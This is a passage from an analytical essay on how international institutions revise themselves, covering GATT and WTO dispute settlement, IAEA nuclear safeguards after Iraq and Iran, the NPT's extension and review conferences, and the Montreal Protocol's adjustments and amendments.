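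By then GATT had more than eighty members, and most of their officials had played no part in the negotiations of the 1940s. Panels that tried to write in the old diplomatic style produced several rulings around 1980 that Hudec calls embarrassingly poor. One dispute, over American tax breaks for exporters, lasted from 1972 to 1984. A few carefully argued rulings from the same period were much better received. GATT's secretariat concluded that panels now needed to persuade governments by legal reasoning, and it got the governments to agree to a legal staff. The rulings improved, and governments brought 115 complaints in the 1980s, more than in the three previous decades combined.

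The change in how GATT handled disputes passes Haas's test for learning. GATT officials had believed that tactful ambiguity settled disputes. When they saw that it no longer worked, they adopted a different theory of why governments comply. No war or change in the balance of power forced them to do so, although the old method failed because membership had grown.

### The veto that governments rarely used

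Until 1989 every step in a GATT dispute needed consensus, so the accused government could block a panel from forming. If a panel did form and ruled against it, the government could stop members from adopting the ruling, leaving it without legal force. It could also veto trade sanctions. Members authorised sanctions only once in GATT's history, and the Netherlands, which received the permission, never used it.

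Hudec and colleagues found that GATT's dispute procedure worked fairly well, though it looks hopeless on paper. Of the 207 complaints, 88 led to a ruling, and 68 of those rulings went against the accused government. Of the 67 such cases with a known outcome, 45 ended in full satisfaction for the complainant and 15 in partial satisfaction, a success rate of 90 per cent. The full membership also decided on 63 panel rulings and upheld 58 of them. For most of the other panel rulings, the parties settled before the membership decided.

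Counting only rulings makes the system look more successful than it was, because a government that expects to be ignored may drop its complaint before a ruling. Hudec and colleagues therefore reviewed dropped complaints and judged nine of them valid. With these and the settled cases included, the success rate was 88 per cent. They lacked the information to judge another 18 abandoned complaints, but thought that some of those were probably valid too. Governments abandoned 35 per cent of complaints in the 1980s, compared with less than 20 per cent in the 1950s and 1970s, and they attribute part of the rise to tougher resistance by the accused governments. The WTO's later publication *GATT disputes* lists 316 disputes up to 1995, but this does not contradict the earlier count, because it covers a longer period and uses a somewhat different definition.

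Hudec attributes the high success rate to the strongest members wanting the system to work. Rules saved them from negotiating every dispute from scratch, gave their companies some certainty, and helped their governments resist protectionists at home. He infers that political will matters more than binding procedure.

Governments did eventually use the veto freely, once they had agreed on a new system without one. By Hudec's provisional figures for 1990 to 1995, members failed to adopt 12 of the last 29 GATT rulings, including six of the last nine. In his view, a government that blocked a ruling had always weakened a procedure it might need later, but this stopped mattering once everybody knew that the procedure was about to end.

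### How the veto on rulings ended

Early in the Uruguay Round, governments intended to keep the veto that let the losing side block a ruling. In December 1988 they agreed to make the creation of a panel almost automatic, and in 1989 they put this and other modest improvements into effect on trial until the end of the round. They kept the veto on rulings because the prevailing opinion was that disputes went better when the accused government took part voluntarily, and that forcing rulings on unwilling governments would achieve little.

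They changed their minds in less than a year. A US trade law of 1988 had greatly expanded the use of unilateral sanctions against countries that Washington considered unfair traders. The other members called a special session to demand that the United States back down. American officials answered that GATT's procedure was too slow and too weak to protect US trade, and singled out the veto. The others then offered to accept a much stricter procedure if the United States promised to use it for its complaints instead of punishing countries on its own authority. By the end of 1990 negotiators had agreed on the new system.

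Since the WTO's rules took effect in 1995, consensus has been required to reject a panel's report rather than to adopt it. A report therefore stands unless every member, including the government that won, agrees to reject it. A losing government can appeal to a standing Appellate Body on points of law, and if it still does not comply, the winner has an automatic right to retaliate. Members also planned to review the whole procedure after four years.

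Negotiators had learned from experience that the veto was a weakness, and they already had a working procedure to build on. But Hudec thinks governments removed the veto because they feared that American sanctions would wreck the system at once, and preferred the more distant risk that the new rules would demand too much. He saw no sign that political support for compliance had grown, and he warned in 1999 that governments would defy some of the new rulings.

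The early numbers were still encouraging. Governments brought 98 cases in the first 3.3 years, or about 30 a year, compared with about 16 a year between 1990 and 1993. Hudec estimated that the old system would have had about 19 a year if its caseload had kept growing as before. Some of the increase must have come from the new agreements on services, intellectual property and other subjects, which gave governments more grounds for complaint.

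### How one member could stop appeals

The members had removed the veto on rulings but kept it on the appointment of appeal judges, which required consensus. The Appellate Body had seven seats, and each appeal needed three judges. From 2017 the United States refused to approve new judges, arguing that the body had gone beyond its authority and created obligations that members had never agreed to. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, and the Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals.

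Panels still issue reports, but a government that loses can appeal to a body that has no judges, which leaves the ruling pending indefinitely. The losing side can therefore block a ruling roughly as it could under GATT. The United States, which had pressed hardest for binding rulings in 1989, made this possible thirty years later.

The EU, China, Canada and several other members worked around the problem in 2020 by agreeing to have arbitrators hear appeals in their disputes with each other, under a provision already in the WTO's rules. This took only a few months because they did not need anyone else's consent. The arrangement does not cover disputes with countries outside it, and the United States did not join.

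Efforts to repair the dispute settlement system for all members have gone badly. In 2022 ministers set a deadline of the end of 2024. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), compiled by Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe, a Guatemalan diplomat, Marco Molina, ran informal talks and produced a full draft text in February 2024. Reports emerged a week later that his government had dismissed him, and his talks ended. Usha Dwarka-Canabady took over the talks in May. In December Petter Ølberg, who chaired the WTO's General Council, reported some progress, but members missed the deadline. The timeline records no narrowing of differences on dispute settlement since then.

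### From Doha to Yaoundé

Negotiations on the trade rules themselves have stalled for longer. No general round has succeeded since 1994, and members have never concluded the Doha Round, which they launched in November 2001. They have reached some narrower agreements, including one on fishing subsidies that is now in force and that 119 members had accepted by March 2026.

The WTO now has 166 members and still takes decisions by consensus, which is much harder than it was for GATT's 23 members in 1947. If each member had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, 23 members would approve about 79 per cent of proposals, and 166 members about 19 per cent. This is only an illustration, because real governments do not act independently and small ones rarely hold out alone. Other treaties avoid the difficulty. For example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer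 can tighten existing controls by a majority vote that binds everyone.

The latest ministerial conference, held in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026, shows how a single objection can bring down several agreements. The most pressing item was a ban, repeatedly renewed since 1998, on customs duties for electronic transmissions such as downloads and streamed films. The United States wanted to make the ban permanent, while India and other developing countries worried about lost tax revenue. On 29 March, Reuters' *WTO Talks Near Deal on Reform Roadmap Amid US-India E-Commerce Deadlock* (2026) reported that ministers were also close to agreeing a plan to reform the WTO, with a timetable and a list of issues that included decision-making.

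Progress on reform depended on settling the dispute over digital duties. Africanews' *WTO talks in Yaounde end in deadlock over e-commerce customs duties* (2026), based on an AFP report, says that negotiators had been moving towards a five-year extension of the ban when Brazil refused to go beyond two years, in protest at the lack of progress on agriculture. The conference ended without agreement on reform, agriculture or digital duties, and the ban lapsed. India separately prevented members from adding an agreement on investment to the WTO's rules, although 129 members backed it.

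Official accounts of the result are more favourable. *14th WTO Ministerial Conference Concluded in Yaoundé* (2026), from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), lists a joint declaration by supporters of the investment agreement among the concrete outcomes. Ministers also adopted three decisions, but according to Goh's *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations* (2026), members had already endorsed two of them in Geneva, and the third concerned fishing subsidies. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) describes a shift towards agreements among groups of willing members, which would extend the approach of the 2020 appeal arrangement to new subjects.

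That shift has led to a new dispute. In early October 2026 the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for formally accepting an e-commerce agreement among some members, and the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). Reform talks continue on four topics: decision-making, development, fair competition and the WTO's basic purposes. After a session on 23 October, the WTO (2026) reported more focused discussion, but members still disagreed about whether to reopen existing rules. Ungphakorn and Wolfe find that members broadly agree the WTO should keep deciding by consensus, the rule that makes the rest of the system so hard to revise.

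### Why members could keep trying

Trade negotiators have failed often, but most of their failures did little harm. When the ITO collapsed, the tariff cuts of 1947 stayed in force. During the third round of GATT talks, at Torquay, American delegates made it known that the charter was dead, and the bargaining continued. Governments stopped using the dispute procedure in the 1960s and were able to resume using it ten years later. The failure at Yaoundé did not itself impose duties on digital trade, since each country can still choose not to charge them.

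In each case the old rules continued to apply while members argued about new ones. Members kept trading, so they kept running into problems they needed to discuss. They also expected to meet again, which gave them a reason to honour rulings they could have blocked. Hudec's figures for the 1990s are good evidence for this, because governments began to block rulings when the old procedure was coming to an end.

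In the ratio T/c, T was very long because no failed round came close to making further attempts impossible. Members therefore had time for slow revision cycles. They took about fifteen years to get from the poor rulings of around 1980 to the binding system of 1995. They settled the main features of that system in 1990 but had to wait more than four years for the rest of the Uruguay Round before they could use it.

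The delays hurt some countries more than others. GATT concentrated on industrial tariffs in the 1950s, which did little for countries with hardly any industry, and it became known as a rich men's club. Toye suggests that the ITO might have served poorer countries better, though he calls this speculative because nobody knows how the ITO's many exceptions would have worked.

Failures that do little harm also give governments little reason to finish reforms. Governments gave up the veto on rulings in 1989 because the United States wanted a stricter procedure and had threatened something worse. The loss of the Appellate Body has not had the same effect. Before the Yaoundé conference, the chair of the WTO's dispute settlement body consulted members twice about repairing the system. According to EIN Presswire's *Ministers exchange views on key WTO topics, consider paths forward at MC14*, she told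 ministers there that members overwhelmingly called it a priority, but many preferred to resume work after the conference, once the time was right.

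## Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

Trade negotiators could fail repeatedly because the old rules stayed in force while they argued. After Hiroshima, governments had no such rules for nuclear weapons. The United States first tried to settle the whole matter in one agreement, and when that failed, governments built an inspection system piece by piece. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had evaded it for years.

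### The Baruch Plan

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. A group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, prepared the American position. Reactors and bombs use the same uranium, and some of the same plants can serve both. The group did not believe that inspection alone could catch a country misusing plants it ran itself. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. A government caught running such a plant would then be in breach, whatever it claimed to intend.

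Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose as negotiator, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. He wanted violators to be punished and no great power to be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. At the end of December the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

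The order of steps was a serious obstacle because the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs. But a ban without inspections would have relied on trust alone. Baruch's attack on the veto also gave the Soviets an easy reason to refuse, a year after the great powers had insisted on the veto in the UN Charter. A gentler plan might well have failed too, since Stalin already had a bomb programme and little reason to stop it.

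Because the parts of the plan depended on one another, governments could not adopt only the ones they agreed on. The plan's failure left no rules in force, and for the next decade no international body inspected any country's nuclear plants.

### Inspecting what states declare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had the more modest task of helping countries use nuclear energy and checking that they did not use this help for military purposes. Its rules for these checks, known as safeguards, went through three versions in ten years.

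The first version of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, from 1961, covered only small reactors, and the agency extended it to larger ones in 1964. A second version followed in 1965, and by 1968 it also covered plants that make nuclear fuel and plants that extract plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from spent fuel. Both versions applied only to particular facilities and materials, usually because the supplying country demanded inspections. A government could therefore legally run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one.

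The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, was meant to close that gap. It let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being and forbade other members to acquire any. Those other members had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In 1971 the IAEA's board approved a standard agreement for this purpose, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

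These agreements required comprehensive declarations from states, but inspectors had few ways to find out what a state had left out. A government first gave the agency a list of its nuclear material and the places that held it. The two then agreed on points at those sites where inspectors could take measurements. Inspectors counted and weighed material, attached seals, installed cameras and compared their results with the operator's accounts. If declared material was missing, they had a good chance of noticing. But the accounts would still balance if a government had left a stock of uranium or a secret plant off its list.

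The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere if it thought a government's information was inadequate. But it had little independent information to base a request on, and before the 1990s it had never used this power to look for an undeclared plant.

Some governments had wanted to limit inspectors' powers. Japan's nuclear industry worried that it might have to shut down plants for inspections, and several states feared an overbearing inspectorate that would demand access for its own sake, according to the political scientist Barbara Koremenos in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). The weakness therefore came partly from the need to get industrial countries to join. It was also foreseeable, since Acheson and Lilienthal's group had doubted in 1946 that inspectors could police plants under national control.

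### What the war uncovered in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq secretly began trying to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not enter.

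The programme came to light because Iraq lost a war fought for other reasons. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. In April 1991 the UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq disclosing and giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Inspectors gained the right to go almost anywhere, and governments gave them intelligence about where to look.

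Iraq still tried to hide its enrichment equipment. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks leaving a site near Fallujah with large magnets used for enrichment, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted that it had enriched uranium in secret. In September inspectors found documents on bomb design. When the inspectors refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi forces surrounded them in a car park for four days. Western intelligence agencies had also missed much of the programme before the war.

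The IAEA began with changes that needed no new treaty. In 1992 its board reaffirmed the right to special inspections and asked governments to report new nuclear facilities at the design stage. The agency soon tested its powers in North Korea, where laboratory samples suggested that the government had made more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency had become better at detecting undeclared activity, but it could not force a government to admit inspectors.

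Later that year the agency started a reform programme, called 93+2 because officials hoped to finish it in two years. In 1995 the board approved the measures that fell within the agency's existing powers. The rest needed governments' consent, and the board adopted them on 15 May 1997 as a model Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its safeguards agreement.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

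According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the protocol aims to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. Under it, governments report on their whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and in some cases can visit other places. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which may reveal undeclared work.

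This meets Haas's test for learning because the theory behind the inspections had changed. The agency had assumed that a cheating state would divert material from plants that inspectors already watched. After Iraq, it tried to understand a country's whole nuclear programme and look for inconsistencies.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First safeguards system | 1961 | – |
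| Second system, later extended to more kinds of plant | 1965 | 4 years |
| Comprehensive agreements | 1971 | 6 years |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme | 1991 | 20 years |
| Additional Protocol approved | 1997 | 6 years |
| Protocol and comprehensive agreement in force in 137 states | End of 2024 | 27 years |

The revision cycle took six years if it ends with the first protocol in force. Australia signed in September 1997, and its protocol took effect less than three months later. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* lists much slower cases. Albania's protocol took effect six years after signature, and Armenia's took almost seven. The board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

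According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 states, or 73 per cent of those without nuclear weapons, had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Another 47 had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, and four had neither. A state without the protocol isn't necessarily hiding anything, since many of the 47 have hardly any nuclear industry. But nobody can require a government to join. Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards, and a draft text for an NPT review conference called joining it a state's "sovereign decision", as Hiroshima for Peace reports.

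Even a small correction can take decades. States with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most inspections. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original protocol was a weakness and approved a stricter version. Five states switched to the stricter version in 2024, but 15 still used the original, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency no longer draws conclusions about whether those 15 states comply.

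### When states plan to renegotiate

The NPT's drafters did expect to learn from experience, and they gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years. Koremenos built a mathematical model of such choices in her 2001 article, which Simmons and Steinberg (2007) reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*. Two states can make an agreement that will bring them a known total gain, g, in each period, but they do not know how it will be divided. The first expects a share m and the second expects the rest. Measured against what they would normally have without an agreement, their actual results in each period are:

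Y₁ = m + e + u₁

Y₂ = g − (m + e) + u₂

The term e is the difference between the expected division and the actual one. It is fixed once the agreement starts, but neither side can observe it directly. The terms u₁ and u₂ are noise, such as a good harvest or a recession, and change every period. Each state sees only its total result, so it has to work out over time how much of a good or bad year came from the agreement.

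The states can sign one long agreement or a short one followed by renegotiation. If they renegotiate, they use what they have learned to bring the division back towards the original bargain. Renegotiating becomes more valuable as uncertainty about e grows, because more can go wrong with the division, and less valuable as noise grows, because the states learn less in the first period. Over a longer horizon, they should also wait longer before renegotiating when there is more noise.

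In Koremenos's simulations the total gain is 8, and each side expects 4. If a surprise shifts 2 from one side to the other, they get 6 and 2 instead. The simulations deduct 0.5 for renegotiating and 1 for breaking the agreement. One long agreement is better when there is a 30 per cent chance of a surprise in each direction, but renegotiation becomes better as those chances rise towards 50 per cent.

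Dislike of risk explains little of that switch. By a rough calculation from the same numbers, an even chance of gaining or losing 2 is as bad for each state as losing about 0.06 per period, far less than the loss from renegotiating. The long agreement does worse mainly because a state that finds it has lost out will break the agreement. A planned renegotiation gives that state a reason to stay.

Renegotiating an agreement is not worthwhile when the effort outweighs the value of a better division of the gains. Koremenos notes that the effort grows with the number of parties and may become prohibitive in a large group. States may then do better to give an institution the power to adjust the terms, as they did with the International Monetary Fund. The IAEA does not have that power over safeguards. Its board can write a better protocol, but each government decides whether to accept it.

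### Why the treaty had a 25-year term

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the NPT to last indefinitely, while several American allies objected. West German officials feared that their industry would fall behind, and the Swiss thought nuclear technology too unpredictable for a permanent commitment. Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation* that Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against locking future generations in "an iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every state that did not choose to leave.

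The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit. Under the compromise, members would meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. West Germany had wanted a first term of five to ten years. Onderco cites a historian who attributes the longer term to the nuclear age itself being barely 25 years old.

The model fits this bargaining well. States with nuclear weapons had little to lose from a permanent treaty. The others might find that they had given up such weapons while their neighbours acquired them, or that inspections had damaged their nuclear industries. States would need a long time to separate the treaty's effects from other influences on security and growth, which is a reason for a long first term. Koremenos says that one case cannot test the prediction about uncertainty, but her later article, *Contracting around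 International Uncertainty*, found support for the theory in a random sample of international agreements.

States may also want a short term for reasons other than uncertainty. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to become more powerful loses something by making an agreement hard to leave. This could apply to West Germany or Japan in the 1960s, when their economies were growing fast.

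### The extension of 1995

Members held review conferences every five years and learned much about the issues that had worried them. In 1980 they could not agree on how well the treaty was working for trade in civilian nuclear technology or for disarmament. By 1985 much of the uncertainty about trade had gone, because members could buy nuclear technology under safeguards and new suppliers such as France and West Germany had emerged. Fears that the treaty would prevent European integration proved unfounded. Koremenos counts 163 parties at the 1995 conference in New York, which extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Interviews with participants suggested that nearly all had arrived in favour of some extension, which she considers powerful evidence of learning.

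But they disagreed about what kind of extension. By then the European allies had dropped their objections, partly because the United States had given them military aid and security guarantees. The main resistance came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Critics of a permanent treaty wanted to keep pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm, and Onderco describes proposals for conditional or rolling extensions that would have done so. *A subtle call to greatness* attributes the permanent extension to American power and to a US delegation that outmanoeuvred others at the conference. Both accounts can be partly right, since states may have learned that the treaty was worth keeping but not that it should be permanent.

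The model also leaves out the kind of error that Iraq exposed. Diplomats could discuss the growth of nuclear trade and treaty membership at a conference because they could see both, but the four review conferences held between 1975 and 1990 did not reveal Iraq's secret enrichment programme.

Making the treaty permanent two years before the Additional Protocol existed also had a drawback, because supporters of stricter inspections could no longer refuse an extension until others accepted the protocol. They might not have tried this anyway, because a failed bargain could have ended the treaty. The 25-year clause let members decide how long to keep the NPT but did not let them rewrite the rest of it.

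### Iran without inspectors

The Iraqi case shows that learning can depend heavily on luck. Reactor operators can report near misses to one another, but a government with a secret weapons programme has strong reasons to hide it. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, inspectors might not have learned about the programme until much later, perhaps after Iraq had built a bomb.

In Iran, war has had the opposite effect on inspections. Iran had applied the Additional Protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers without ratifying it. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol later that month, according to a timeline published by KVIA. Inspectors could still visit declared sites under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, and by 2025 they did so almost daily.

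In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation. Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo in September on resuming inspections, but they had not put it into effect by late October, as Massoud (2025) reported in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

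In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Iran had enriched the 440.9 kg to about 60 per cent. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so the stock could supply about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025 (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*). Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began first.

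Iraq had to accept intrusive inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Iran is under no comparable settlement and argues that it need not allow full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran is still legally obliged to grant access, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Iran also accuses the agency of helping its attackers, which Grossi denies. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Even if the findings did not cause the attacks, other governments may conclude that openness to inspectors is dangerous.

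### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without adopting a final document, partly because of the dispute over Iran. The final draft stated that Iran must never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats quoted anonymously in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus.

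Negotiators had already greatly weakened the draft. They had removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", concerns about North Korea's weapons, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for their expired arms treaty, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also ended without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and that review conferences should not focus on such issues. In 2015 the issue was a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Viet said there were difficulties with more than one section of the 2026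 text, so removing the passage on Iran might not have been enough.

Viet called the third failure "disastrous", but *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, from the German research institute SWP, argues that the record of earlier conferences and the reaction to this one show that the treaty remains resilient. The treaty stays in force even if a conference fails, because members made it permanent in 1995, but this also means that no expiry date forces them to agree on repairs. Members last adopted a full final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

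## The Montreal Protocol and experimentalist governance

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every party, including any that voted against them. Members of the NPT, by contrast, cannot impose stricter inspections on a government that objects. Less than three years after agreeing to halve their use of the most important ozone-destroying chemicals, the Montreal parties agreed to phase them out completely.

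The Montreal Protocol has become the favourite example of experimentalist governance. Whether it offers much guidance for AI depends on how much of its success came from its procedure rather than from the nature of the ozone problem.

### Starting with an agreement that cut nothing

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift up to the ozone layer, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Companies used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, insulating foam and solvents. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and wanted other countries to do the same, while European governments preferred a cap on production.

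They had not settled this dispute when they adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention committed its parties to research, monitoring and information sharing, and set out how they could add binding protocols later. It did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s, a loss that no model had predicted.

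Scientists were still arguing about the cause of this "ozone hole" when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten more years to comply. Under the original text of the *Montreal Protocol*, the 50 per cent cut would apply unless a two-thirds majority, representing two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise.

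The parties also agreed to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, based on reports from expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Governments therefore set a date for reconsidering their first guess at the limits without yet knowing what was wrong with it.

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the treaty in two ways.

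| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Changing the limits on chemicals already covered | Adding chemicals or changing other parts of the treaty |
| Notice | Six months before the meeting | Six months before the meeting |
| Vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds of parties voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest | Two-thirds of parties voting |
| Parties bound | All | Only those that ratify |
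| Entry into force | Normally six months after official notification | After enough ratifications, usually 20 |
| Time taken after the 1990 London meeting | 8 months | 25 months |

Under the 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority for an adjustment had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the biggest users of CFCs a large say. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and other countries, so that neither group could outvote the other and no single country had a veto. The parties have so far made their adjustments by consensus, but a government that holds out knows that, unlike a WTO member, it can be outvoted.

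Two sets of adjustments to the Montreal Protocol each took effect about eight months after the parties adopted them. The first was adopted on 29 June 1990 and took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The second was adopted on 7 December 1995 and took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the UN's *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The delay was longer than six months because the six-month waiting period starts only when the UN notifies the parties. The rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* lets the parties choose a different delay. Proposals also require six months' notice, so the usual procedure takes just over a year once somebody has drafted a proposal.

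### From a halving to a ban

| Decision | Limits on the original CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989; 20% cut from 1993; 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995; 85% cut from 1997; complete phase-out from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994; complete phase-out from 1996 |

The evidence changed soon after the Montreal meeting. Research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987 tied the ozone loss to chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists blamed CFCs for the hole and reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Earlier that month DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had refused to stop producing them. It reversed its position within days of the panel's report. The treaty's own panels reported in 1989 that much deeper cuts were necessary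 and technically possible.

The parties adopted the phase-out in London 33 months after the Montreal meeting. They brought it forward in Copenhagen 29 months later. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives September 1993 as the date those adjustments became binding on all parties. Some CFC uses with no substitute, such as asthma inhalers, remained exempt.

This was learning by Haas's test. The models behind the 1987 limits had left out the chemical reactions on polar cloud particles that turned out to cause most of the damage in Antarctica. Commercial interests also favoured a ban, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue and a company with good substitutes could profit. But those interests had existed before the panel's report in March 1988, and DuPont had still refused to stop making CFCs. The timing of its reversal suggests that the science mattered.

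Persuading developing countries to join required money as well as evidence. China and India had stayed out of the treaty, and their growing demand for refrigerators could have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere. The London meeting set up a Multilateral Fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals, and both countries joined by 1992. In November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

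### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, largely because of the Montreal Protocol's bans. The parties decided to control HFCs under the Protocol, relying on a duty in the Vienna Convention to guard against harmful changes in climate.

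HFCs were a new group of chemicals, so the parties needed an amendment. They negotiated for seven years before adopting it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, and it came into force on 1 January 2019. Ten years after its adoption, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and the other 23 are not bound by it.

The amendment sets different timetables for different groups of countries. Most industrial countries began cutting in 2019 and must reach an 85 per cent reduction by 2036. Most developing countries started in 2024 and have until 2045 to reach 80 per cent, while a smaller group starts in 2028 and must reach 85 per cent by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that almost all parties have met their first targets.

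The revision cycle took over nine years from the start of talks to entry into force, much longer than the ones that ended in London and Copenhagen. The parties were adding a chemical and, in effect, a second purpose to the treaty. A procedure for quick adjustments helps only with problems that the original agreement already covers.

### Somebody was still making CFC-11

By 2010 the ban on making CFCs for most uses covered every country. In May 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although they should have been falling. Some CFC-11 leaks from old refrigerators and insulating foam, but these leaks could not easily explain the increase. Scientists later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large share of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam manufacturers using the banned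 chemical.

The parties asked their expert panels to investigate, and the Chinese government inspected foam factories and closed illegal production. The emissions, which came mainly from factories in north-eastern China, then fell significantly (Axios, *UN report*, 2023). Scientists took about six years to notice and report the problem, but governments then brought emissions down in a year or two.

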